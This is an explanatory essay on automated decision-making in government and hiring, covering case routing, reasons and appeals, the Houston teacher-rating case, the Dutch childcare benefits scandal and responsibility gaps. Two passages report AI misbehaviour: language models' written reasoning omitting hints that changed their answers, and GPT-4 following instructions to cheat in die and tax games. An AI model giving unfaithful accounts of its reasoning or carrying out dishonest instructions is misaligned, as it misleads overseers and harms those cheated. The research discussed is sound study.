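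Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to receive a job offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Since the last two figures are almost equal, the extra recruits seem to have been about as likely as the others to stay for a month. Transcripts showed that the AI drew out more information relevant to the job. Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% chose the AI.

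In this experiment the machine gathered the information and people combined it, which reverses the division of labour that Kuncel and colleagues' findings support. The results show that an AI can take over the interview for this kind of job, but not that recruiters should keep the final decision, because no group of applicants had a formula decide instead. A month is also a short time to judge a recruit.

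Another design lets the system decide the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to people. Suppose a system classifies 8,000 of 10,000 claims as clear and gets 98% of them right, but would get only 65% of the other 2,000 right. Caseworkers would get 85% of the clear claims and 75% of the uncertain ones right.

| Who decides | Right decisions out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers decide every claim | 8,300 |
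| The system decides every claim | 9,140 |
| The system decides the clear claims, caseworkers the rest | 9,340 |

Sharing the work between the system and caseworkers gives the best result and leaves caseworkers with only a fifth of the files. McLaughlin and Spiess add that the system should make no recommendation in uncertain cases, so that the person can use what she knows without worrying about going against a recommendation. Similarly, when DWP's model for Universal Credit advances sends a request to a caseworker, she isn't shown the score.

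The gain depends on caseworkers being better than the system at the uncertain claims, which may be hard for everyone, and on the system being right about which claims are clear. Robodebt's calculation for Anna followed exactly from her records, so nothing in them would have marked her case as doubtful. An institution that routes cases this way still needs to let people raise facts that the system never had.

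A third possibility is to restrict the grounds on which people may override an algorithm. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, in which managers who more often overrode a job test ended up with worse recruits. A court could require a judge who overrides the algorithm to name a specific fact that it doesn't use and that somebody else can check, such as a place in a treatment programme. Kentucky's "flight risk" would not meet this requirement, because the score already estimates that risk.

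Even under tighter rules, overrides can still go mostly in one direction. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, court officers could recommend an override only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. A court would have trouble checking whether those recommendations were right, since it can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

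## Reasons, appeals and responsibility

Even if software became so accurate that no judge or caseworker could improve on it, people could still object to its decisions. Someone refused a benefit might complain that nobody gave her a reason, that the software judged her by what other people had done, that she had no way to challenge the result, or that nobody would answer for a mistake. More accuracy would not resolve these objections, because they are about how an institution should treat the person it judges.

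### The duty to give reasons

*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) lists several purposes of giving reasons. Giving someone reasons, rather than only using force, shows respect for her as a person who can think and argue. It also gives her something to criticise even when she can't appeal, as when a supreme court publishes its judgment. Finally, reasons make people more willing to accept an institution's authority.

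These benefits don't show that an institution wrongs anyone by deciding without reasons. The philosophers David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that it sometimes does, in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, which appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2023. In outline, their argument runs:

1. Someone who makes an important decision about another person owes her due consideration.
2. Due consideration requires good grounds for beliefs about the person, and proper weight for the facts that matter.
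3. A decision-maker who relies on an opaque system often can't tell which facts produced the result, or whether those facts matter.
4. She may therefore fail in her duty, even if the result is correct.
5. This is a strong reason against using such a system, though other reasons could outweigh it.

Suppose a lender's model lowers an applicant's score because she typed her name without capital letters. People who do this may repay less often, but a loan officer who sees only the word "refuse" can't ask whether typing habits should count against anyone. This objection applies to opaque systems, but automated decisions can also use a simple table of points, which lets the officer see what is counted.

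A common reply is that this holds machines to a higher standard than people. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the right. When the researchers asked why, the shoppers talked about quality, and none mentioned position. A judge may know just as little about why she distrusts a defendant.

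The duty of due consideration avoids this charge because it applies to people too. A judge who refuses bail because of a prejudice she hasn't noticed has also failed to consider the defendant properly. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) similarly argues that opaque decisions can threaten people's control over their lives, whether a human or a machine makes them.

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) adds that public officials can explain a decision without examining their private motives, by saying what the rationale was, whether they treated like cases alike and whether they had the authority to decide. An agency that uses software can answer the same questions if it doesn't use technical detail or commercial secrecy to avoid them. On this view, the agency owes its explanation to the political community and may give it to elected representatives.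 That would suit a system with good reasons for secrecy, but it does little for a claimant who wants to know why her payment stopped.

The third step of the argument is the most doubtful. Doctors rely on laboratory tests that they couldn't explain, and nobody thinks they have failed to consider their patients. An accurate opaque system may be acceptable if an agency can meet its duty by choosing a well-tested procedure, but testing is not enough if the agency owes consideration in each decision. This second view is more convincing when a decision weighs a person's interests against other people's, because testing can show that a model predicts well but not that it gives that person's interests the right weight.

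### Justifying a decision and describing its cause

A claimant with more than £16,000 in savings usually can't get Universal Credit. "You have £17,000, and the limit is £16,000" is a reason that justifies a refusal. The claimant can reply that the sum is wrong, or that the money belongs to her mother.

Suppose a model selects her claim for investigation, and its developer tells her, "Your score was 0.62. If you had not changed your address, it would have been 0.48, below the threshold of 0.5." This may accurately describe what raised the score, but it doesn't explain why moving house should make anyone a suspect.

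Conversely, an institution can give a good reason that had nothing to do with its decision. An official who dislikes a claimant can find a rule that justifies refusing her. Language models make such reasons very easy to produce. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Newer models may report their reasons more faithfully, but a fluent explanation is not evidence that a model has done so.

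A claimant can still use a justification written after the decision, because she can check it against the facts and the law, but she can't use it to find out whether her nationality affected the result. An auditor could find that out by running thousands of records through the system with only the nationality changed. The claimant needs the justification and the auditor needs the cause, so an agency that publishes only one has not met both needs.

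Even a clear explanation may leave people feeling that a decision was unjust. For *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Reuben Binns and colleagues showed participants hypothetical decisions explained in different ways, such as by how much each fact had counted or by which past case was most similar. The style of explanation mattered mainly to participants who could compare several styles, and no style was clearly best. Some participants thought it unfair to base any important decision on past data, however good the explanation.

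### The right to be judged as an individual

Solove and Matsumi (2024) share some of that unease, arguing that decisions about people call for moral and emotional judgement, and that software changes the decision itself when it leaves out what it can't count. An assessment of whether a mother looks after her child can become a count of the medical appointments she missed. Language models weaken part of this objection because they can read a social worker's notes, but reading about a family's distress is not obviously the same as responding to it properly.

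Grove and Meehl give the usual reply, that human experts generalise too. A social worker who distrusts a mother for missing appointments is relying on other mothers she has known, a smaller sample that nobody recorded. Judging someone as an individual therefore still involves generalising from other people.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available. By that standard, a model that weighs 500 facts may treat people more individually than an official with ten minutes per file. Benjamin Eidelson's more demanding account requires the decision-maker to give proper weight to how someone has used her freedom to shape her own life. A lender can learn something about a borrower's choices from her own repayments, but not from her neighbours' unpaid debts. Both a model and a bank manager can meet or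 fail this standard, depending on the information they use.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gives an example of a further difficulty. A rodeo sells 499 tickets, but there are 1,000 people in the seats. If the organisers sue a spectator chosen at random, the probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%. Civil courts usually require only a probability above 50%, yet it seems wrong to make him pay on this evidence. Most people would still feel uneasy if only ten people had bought tickets and the probability was 99%.

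One explanation is that the evidence would be the same even if this man had paid. A witness who says she saw him climb the fence may be mistaken more than 1% of the time, but her testimony depends on what he did. Robodebt's averages had the same flaw as the ticket count, because they didn't depend on when a person earned the money.

This is a good reason to use statistics only to choose which claims to check, and not to prove a claim wrong. It is a weaker argument against using them for predictions. When a court asks whether a defendant will come to a hearing next month, no witness can have seen the answer yet, so both a judge and a formula have to rely on how the same person, or similar people, behaved before.

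*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) offers a more practical standard. Even an accurate rule will be wrong for some people, so decision-makers should take care to rule out that the person they are judging is an exception. They should consider how far the rule takes account of the person's own circumstances, how uncertain the prediction is, and how badly a mistake would hurt the person, taking more care when the possible harm is greater.

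Suppose two defendants both have a score of 0.3. One score comes from 10,000 similar cases, of which 3,000 had the target outcome. The other comes from 20 cases, of which 6 did. The usual margin of error is about 1 percentage point for the first and 20 points for the second, so the second defendant's real risk could easily be 15% or 45%. A court shouldn't ignore this difference when it decides whom to jail, although a shop could when it chooses whom to send a voucher. Software can report when a score is based on few similar cases, which many judges would find harder to do for their own estimates.

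### Hearings against a computer

A person who is an exception to a rule has to be able to say so. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that automation had undermined the procedures that let Americans do this. The public can usually comment on a general rule before an agency makes it, and a person can have a hearing when the agency applies the rule to her. An automated system makes and applies rules at the same time, without either safeguard.

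An automated system makes rules because programmers change the meaning of a policy when they turn it into code. Colorado's benefits system, for example, contained more than 900 incorrect rules. No elected official had approved these changes, and the public couldn't see the rules to debate them. Claimants got too little notice of why they had lost a benefit, and hearing officers tended to assume that the computer was right. The systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step, so hearing officers had nothing to check.

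Citron also found a flaw in how American courts decide what procedure a person deserves. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, they weigh the value of an extra safeguard against its cost. If an expert would charge $100,000 to find a fault in the code, and a claimant has lost $2,000, the court will refuse to pay for the expert. But if the same fault has cost 5,000 people $2,000 each, finding it is worth $10 million. No single hearing takes the other 4,999 people into account. Citron therefore wanted agencies to look for faults themselves instead of waiting for claimants to prove them.

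### The Houston teachers' case

Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston school district used secret software to rate its teachers. The software, called EVAAS, belonged to the company SAS. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), it compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the average across the state. Dividing the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, gave an index:

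index = (pupils' progress − average progress) / standard error

A teacher with an index below −2 got the lowest of five ratings. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and low scores could be a reason not to renew a teacher's contract.

A simplified example shows how one wrongly entered test score could lead to a teacher losing her job. Suppose her class of 25 makes 2.7 points less progress than average, with a standard error of 1.5. Her index is −1.8, which earns the second-lowest rating. If a clerk enters one pupil's score as 10 points too low, the class average falls by 0.4 points, her index becomes −2.07 and she gets the lowest rating.

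She could not have discovered the error. SAS treated its method as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district, which did not check the scores. The teachers' expert had much more access than any teacher and still couldn't reproduce the scores. The district had also told teachers that correcting one score would require paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores. The judge, Stephen Smith, concluded that a teacher couldn't be sure of her own score without the data behind all the others.

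Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over a drug test. The laboratory's samples no longer existed, so the men couldn't have them tested again, and an appeal court overturned their dismissals. Smith reasoned that Houston's teachers were in a similar position. The district objected that the constitution did not entitle the teachers to SAS's trade secrets. Smith agreed, but said the proper remedy was to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact".

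Smith ruled only that the claim could go to trial, so he never made a final decision on it. He dismissed the teachers' other claims, including one that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching, because the constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. The remaining claim didn't depend on EVAAS being a poor measure. Even a good measure can give a wrong score if someone enters the wrong data, and the teachers had no way to find out whether that had happened.

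The two sides settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on such scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. Education Week (2017) reports that teachers' unions had filed more than a dozen similar lawsuits around the same time.

Institutions often defend secrecy by saying that people would manipulate a system they understood. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that this explanation is incomplete. In Houston, secrecy also prevented the customer, the district itself, from checking the numbers it was using to dismiss people.

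A court in West Virginia reached a similar conclusion in a case about care for a 27-year-old woman with severe developmental disabilities. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes how a contractor's secret algorithm cut her funding from $130,000 to $72,000, so she could no longer live in her family home. The court objected that nobody had told her which factors the algorithm used or given her an "individualized rationale" for the cut.

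Disclosure alone might not have helped her or the teachers much. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which information gives people only the illusion of a remedy. A teacher with the complete EVAAS code would still need a statistician. In Houston a union with over 6,100 members brought the case and an expert testified for the teachers, which few benefit claimants could arrange. Edwards and Veale recommend organisations that act on users' behalf, along with judicial review and assessments of a system's effects.

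Human decisions are also hard to challenge when officials hide their motives. But *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) points out that institutions have put a lot of work into understanding how human decisions go wrong and designing procedures to deal with the errors. They have had much less time to do this for algorithms.

### A human decision or a better machine

Automated decisions can be hard to contest, which is one reason to give everyone a right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) considers four grounds for such a right: accuracy, a person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the lack of individual consideration, and harmful effects on society. He thinks none of them justifies a general right. He also doubts that human and machine decisions are so different. People design and run the machines, so the dispute is more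 about when a person gets involved than whether one does.

Huq still says governments shouldn't use a machine where there is no suitable outcome to predict, or where the decision requires moral judgement. The second exception could be very large, since it would cover much of sentencing and perhaps decisions about taking children from their parents. Elsewhere he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court and would protect privacy, equality and due process. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his aim as "better machines rather than their substitution with humans".

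In statistics, a system is well calibrated if its scores match what happens, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have the target outcome. But in the benefits office with 10,000 claims, 400 of them overpaid, a system that gave every claim a score of 0.04 would be perfectly calibrated and useless for finding the overpaid ones. Huq's right would therefore also have to cover how well the system separates people who have the target outcome from those who don't.

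Appeals to a person can make decisions less accurate. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* describes a hypothetical case in which most of the people who appeal against exam grades are wealthy parents whose children deserved their low marks. If 100 families appeal and 20 of the grades are wrong, reviewers might correct 15 of these but also raise 25 of the 80 grades that were right. Only families who knew how to complain would benefit, and the number of wrong grades would rise from 20 to 30.

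That is a serious objection to appeals as a way of improving average accuracy. But an appeal also lets a person supply a fact that the system doesn't have, which calibration cannot do. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused help with housing because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. She got past the error only because one official chose to investigate. A right to a better system might protect later applicants, but Taylor needed her own case corrected so that she could get housing.

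Huq also mentions Flint, Michigan, which gave up an effective model for finding dangerous water pipes after pressure from residents. When people made the decisions instead, the city found far fewer. Flint is a strong example of the harm that distrust of machines can do. It is a weaker guide to decisions about bail or benefits, because the people affected by those decisions can point out errors in their records.

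### Responsibility gaps and convenient culprits

When an official makes a terrible decision, people can blame her. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that this becomes impossible with machines that learn, because people are responsible only for what they can predict and control. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can fully predict what it will do after it has learned from new data. So when it causes harm, there may be nobody it is fair to hold responsible. Matthias thought society would have to accept this gap or stop using such machines, and he considered the second option unrealistic.

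Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes a different danger, that the wrong person gets the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. When ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft that normally flew itself. Much of the public discussion focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them with so little practice.

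A caseworker who approves a model's recommendations can end up in the same position. She may have a few minutes for each file and no idea why the model flagged it, but she signs the decision. Blaming her also removes the pressure on her managers to fix the system.

The best reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for choosing to use something they can't predict. A man who lets a dangerous dog loose can't predict whom it will bite, but he knows it might bite someone. An agency that buys a learning system knows it will make some mistakes, and can decide whether to test it, limit it or switch it off. The agency may not deserve the same blame as an official who deliberately cheats a claimant, but it still owes a claimant harmed by the system's mistake an explanation and her money back, whether or not she can prove that anyone meant to harm her.

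### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a good test of these ideas because responsibility was spread across almost every part of the state. The Dutch tax administration pays parents an advance towards childcare and settles the amount later. During the 2010s it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, many of them of fraud, and its demands for repayment ruined some families.

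Its most damaging practice was to reclaim the entire benefit over a small mistake. Suppose childcare costs a family €10,000, of which the state pays €8,000 and the parents should pay €2,000. If the parents can prove that they paid only €1,500, the benefit and their payment together cover 95% of the cost. A proportionate rule would let them keep 95% of the benefit and repay €400, but the all-or-nothing rule made them repay the full €8,000.

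From 2013 the administration used a machine-learning model to choose which claims to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. An official then had to look for problems in the highest-scoring claims without being told why they had scored highly, so she could easily be blamed for the system's mistakes.

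In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the Dutch tax administration for its treatment of more than 200 families. The same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the administration, wrote a memo saying that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament didn't learn of the memo until years later. Ministers had demanded a tough approach after organised gangs had committed fraud, and parliament had passed the law and pressed for strict enforcement.

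The courts could have protected the parents, but for years the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule. In October 2019 it decided that the law allowed smaller repayments, although parliament had not changed the relevant text. In 2021 the court acknowledged that it had kept to its strict reading for too long.

The parliamentary committee report *Unprecedented Injustice* (December 2020) criticised the administration, ministers, parliament and the judges. The government resigned in January 2021, and prosecutors decided that month not to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration. A year later the same prime minister, Mark Rutte, was leading a new government. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

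The model learned from data, but people chose to give it nationality, wrote the harsh rule, ignored the warnings and upheld the repayments, so this does not look like the gap that Matthias described. Nearly everyone could also point to someone else. Officials could cite the court, judges the law, and ministers could say that nobody had told them. The scandal supports the view that those who commission and approve a system remain answerable for it, but also shows that this may mean little if nobody has decided beforehand who has to stop it. In Amsterdam, by contrast, one official had the authority to end the welfare model's pilot, and he ended it.

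### Delegation and dishonesty

Delegating to a machine may also change what people are willing to ask for. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this with a game. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported each result. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on, so they could make more by lying. An honest participant would earn about 35 cents, and one who always reported a 6 would earn 60.

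In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. The researchers varied how people instructed the machine. Some wrote a rule stating what to report for each number. Others trained it by choosing example data from an honest, a partly dishonest or a completely dishonest player. A third group set a dial between "maximise accuracy" and "maximise profit".

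| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | about 75% |
| By choosing training data | about 50% |
| By setting a goal on the dial | about 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results among those who did. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people cheat more when they don't have to ask for it explicitly. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that the machine worked out the rest, but she has to face the fact that she is asking for a lie if she writes "if the die shows 1, report 6".

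The stakes were tiny and the participants were not officials, so the percentages are little help in estimating how often an agency would behave badly. But the three methods closely resemble the ways an agency can specify an automated decision system. It can write the rules, choose the training data or set a goal such as reducing payments. If the experiments are a guide, a minister who would never order staff to take money from eligible parents might accept a target that leads to the same result.

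The researchers then had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model. In the die game, the researchers found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. In a second game, where participants declared income and paid tax on it to the Red Cross, they asked machines to cheat slightly more.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* compares how often humans and GPT-4 followed instructions to cheat as much as possible. In the die game, the rates were 42% for humans and 93% for GPT-4. In the tax game, they were 26% and 61%. The humans who refused gave up a bonus to do so.

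An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions worked best at stopping the models. General reminders about honesty were less effective. All four models tested are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. However, GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the easiest to restrain.

Agencies have always depended to some extent on staff who refuse improper instructions or object to them. Palmen's memo did not stop the Dutch repayments, but it later helped show that the administration had known about the problem. Software doing her job would have produced such a memo only if someone had designed it to.

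## The authority to decide by machine in public and private institutions

Sandra Palmen could object to the Dutch repayments because she worked inside the tax administration and saw how it treated parents. Automation leaves fewer people in that position. It also changes who makes policy in practice. Every law leaves some questions to whoever applies it. When software applies the law, its designers answer those questions, and voters may never find out how.

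### From front-line officials to designers

The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for officials who deal directly with the public and have real discretion. In a 1980 book he argued that their habits and shortcuts effectively become government policy. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traced what happened to such officials in two areas of Dutch government.

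Student grants were one example. Officials used to decide for themselves which applicants were gifted enough and poor enough to receive them. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car could conclude that the student didn't need a grant, and a girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. To automate each step, the agency had to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal, and after a new law in 1986 the computer decided alone unless a student objected.

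The other was speeding. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine, and a judge heard the case if the driver still refused to pay. Under the new system, cameras photographed number plates and a central agency sent out fixed fines. The new law no longer allowed prosecutors to reduce a fine if a traffic sign was missing.

The discretion these officials lost passed to designers and legal staff, who now had to define vague terms and decide which databases to link. For example, they turned the rules on students' travel expenses into a formula, and a court later rejected their interpretation. Linking the tax and student grant systems created pressure to use one definition of income for both, and changing that definition changes who gets money.

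The new arrangement had advantages. Automated decisions didn't depend on an official looking out of the window to see who owned a car. Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, whose research Bovens and Zouridis cite, found that decisions followed the law much better when software fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the software covered only part of a decision and officials relied on it too much.

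Political control could also improve if parliament can see the rules, because it can inspect one set of rules but can't supervise the habits of a thousand officials. Dutch politicians approved the laws and the spending on computers, but Bovens and Zouridis found that they never openly debated whether they wanted this kind of government. Bovens and Zouridis proposed that parliament review how a law would be turned into code, that the public have access to the decision rules, and that laws include hardship clauses for plainly unjust results. The law behind Dutch childcare benefits had no general hardship clause until 2020. Van Eck, Bovens and Zouridis (2018) still argued that the old controls by managers, courts and politicians were no longer enough.

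Two Dutch examples can't show how far this has gone elsewhere. Both involved huge numbers of similar cases and laws that programmers could easily write as if-then rules. Bovens and Zouridis left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow. Machine learning extends the change to less rule-bound work, because designers choose the target, the training data and the threshold instead of having to write down every rule.

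Discretion can also pass entirely from government to private companies. Katyal quotes Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman's warning that secret algorithms could allow "corporate capture of public power". In the West Virginia case, for example, a contractor's formula determined how much care a disabled woman could afford. Katyal adds that private companies can often avoid the constitutional duties that bind a government doing the same work.

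### Better decisions that citizens can't follow

Suppose that all this automation makes government more accurate. The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), argues that it could still become less legitimate, meaning that it would have less right to rule. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. He models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's case against "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Estlund had argued that superior knowledge doesn't by itself give anyone a right to rule, because citizens must be able to understand and accept the reasons for decisions. Danaher applies the same idea to machines:

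1. Legitimate public decisions require procedures that people can understand and take part in.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits people's ability to do either.
3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the second step with Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each new item wherever there is room. This wastes less space than grouping similar products, but workers can find things only by following the software's directions. They know the software's purpose but can't understand how it works. He worries that governments will end up in a similar position by adopting one useful system after another.

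In his view, citizens should know more than that a system finds likely tax evaders. People who are subject to the state's power should be able to examine and criticise the factors the system uses, though they don't need every technical detail. Trade secrets make this difficult, as do models whose workings even their developers can't explain. New programs also usually depend on many older ones, which makes them harder to examine.

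Danaher does not want to dismantle automated decision systems. Tax offices often have too few staff to find evasion without them, and a carefully designed algorithm may be less biased than an official. He considers four ways of keeping people involved, starting with human review, and doubts that any one would be enough.

The first step of Danaher's argument is hard to apply. Few people understand how human tax officials choose whom to audit, and if every citizen had to understand every procedure, no modern state would be legitimate. A more reasonable standard is that politicians, journalists and affected people can find out how decisions are made and challenge them. Some algorithms meet that standard better than officials do, as Amsterdam's welfare model did. Danaher's argument is therefore much stronger against a secret or very complex model than against a published table of points.

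### Algorithms as government instruments

Coglianese (2023), in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, thinks existing American law is adequate even for complex models. An agency that fines a company for storing food at the wrong temperature has to show that its thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain how a thermometer works. Coglianese argues that an agency could justify an algorithm in much the same way, by describing the type of algorithm, stating its objective, and showing that it achieves the objective at least as well as the current process. American courts already defer to agencies on many technical questions.

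He also thinks automation can make government more democratic. Programmers need a precisely stated objective, which could push legislators to say more clearly what they want. Software doesn't take bribes, and it won't depart from the law as some of thousands of officials might. Coglianese cites a 2011 study of the 15 most active judges in one disability benefits appeals office, where one judge approved fewer than 10% of claims and another more than 90%.

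The thermometer is a good comparison where the law has already defined a factual question. An inspector can check one thermometer against another, and the law specifies how cold the food must be. But nobody can check one defendant's score of 0.3, because he will either come to court or not. Testing can show only whether about 30% of people with that score miss their hearings. It can't determine which outcome to predict or how much risk to accept. Coglianese's defence assumes that the designers who make those choices answer to the public, but Bovens and Zouridis doubted that they did.

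In 2024 the US Supreme Court also stopped deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws. An agency can still ask judges to defer to its technical predictions, but it has a weaker claim when its code applies the agency's reading of a statute, as the Dutch travel formula did.

Coglianese accepts that an automated state could be cold. He rejects a right to a human decision, since people may be less accurate and more biased than machines, and suggests a "right to human empathy" instead. Agencies would have to give people facing serious decisions someone who listens and helps. He cites an estimate that US federal employees spend 2% of their time communicating with people outside their agencies, and automation could free them to do more. But Catherine Taylor needed an official to fix her background check, and sympathy from someone who couldn't correct the mistake would have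 been little use to her.

### Decisions that no machine may make

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. That argument gets weaker if machines come to judge as well as people do. Zeynep Engin and David Hand tried to avoid this problem in 2025 with the idea of a "non-delegable core" of government decisions. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, say that a decision belongs to this core if it does any of the following:

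- determines someone's fundamental rights
- uses the state's power to coerce
- has irreversible consequences
- requires moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance

Their reason is that somebody has to be responsible. An agency can record and inspect what an algorithm does, but nobody can punish the algorithm, dismiss it or vote it out. A second AI that checks the first doesn't help, because it can't take responsibility either. It also isn't enough that people wrote the rules, since the hardest cases are the ones the rules didn't foresee. Engin and colleagues add that better systems make the problem worse, because officials find it harder to disagree with a system that is usually right.

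The criteria give different results for three familiar decisions.

| Criterion | Parking fine | Benefit eligibility | Criminal sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights | Rarely | Sometimes, if the money pays for food or rent | Yes |
| Coercion | Yes, but mild | Yes, when the state reclaims money | Yes |
| Irreversible consequences | Rarely, because the state can refund the fine | Sometimes, if a refusal leads to eviction | Yes, if the sentence is prison |
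| Unspecifiable moral judgement | Rarely | Sometimes, as when a claimant says she had a good reason for missing an appointment | Yes |

Taken literally, the criteria rule out automatic parking fines, because every fine is coercive. That is too strict, since a driver who is wrongly fined can appeal and get the money back. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundary in each field to later work, but a sensible one would depend partly on how serious the consequences are. Software could then issue parking fines but not prison sentences. For welfare benefits, software could approve claims and calculate payments, but a person would decide whether to reclaim a debt or accept an excuse.

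Responsibility may also depend less on a human decision-maker than it seems to. Engin and colleagues describe how ministers traditionally took responsibility for every decision made under their authority, although they saw very few of them. If a minister can answer for a clerk she has never met, she can arguably answer for software that she approved. Unlike software, the clerk could refuse an improper order. But a clerk with two minutes per file is unlikely to refuse anything, and research on human review shows that it is difficult to make an official's involvement more than a formality.

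Keeping a human in charge can also do serious harm. If a model could identify people who can safely be released but whom judges would jail, insisting on the judge's decision keeps those people in jail. Engin and colleagues accept that algorithms may produce better results but say this doesn't settle who should decide. Their position is more convincing for sentencing, where people disagree about what a good result is, than for a bail decision that depends mainly on whether someone will come to court.

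### Tests from administrative law

Instead of forbidding certain kinds of delegation, a government could attach conditions to it. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs*, looks for such conditions in American administrative law, which controls agencies that know more about their subjects than the legislators and judges who oversee them. His own question is when people should let AI systems help govern AI, for example by setting the level of risk at which a company must test a new model. But his lessons can also serve as tests for a benefits office:

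- **Purpose.** Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and has to be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. "Reduce fraud" would tell a benefits office very little, while "stop a payment only when the office is at least 80% sure" would give it a usable limit.
- **Limits.** Some decisions may be too important to delegate. Caputo suggests that people should keep substantial control over how the military uses autonomous AI.
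- **Reasons.** Courts check whether an agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, even when they can't judge whether its answer was correct.
- **Participation.** Agencies usually have to announce a proposed rule and consider the public's comments, which may include facts that the agency didn't know.

Robodebt would have failed at least two of these tests. Experts could have told the department that many claimants had irregular earnings, and the department never properly established that the law allowed averaging. The tests are useful for minor decisions as well as serious ones, and they give a court something definite to check.

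The comparison between agencies and software has a weakness, because much of the control over agencies works through people. Officials worry about their careers and reputations, and Congress can question them in public. These pressures don't work on software, so they have to fall on whoever runs it. Caputo hopes that researchers will eventually be able to examine an AI's reasoning more closely than anyone can examine an official's. He calls his analysis preliminary, and he doesn't say how strict each test should be.

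### The case against predicting individuals

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues would put a heavier burden on agencies. For *Against Predictive Optimization*, they reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight predictive systems with particularly serious consequences, and found the same seven flaws in all of them. The table's second column gives evidence that could answer each objection.

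| Recurring flaw | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | A trial in which acting on the predictions improves people's outcomes |
| The target is not what the institution really cares about | Similar results with other reasonable targets |
| The training cases differ from the people the system will judge | A test on recent local cases |
| Nobody can predict some outcomes well | Much better accuracy than a simple rule |
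| Technical adjustments don't cure unequal performance between groups | Similar error rates in use, or a public case for accepting the difference |
| Proper appeals use up the money that automation was meant to save | A budget that includes appeals |
| People change their behaviour to get a better score | Repeated tests after people have learned the rule |

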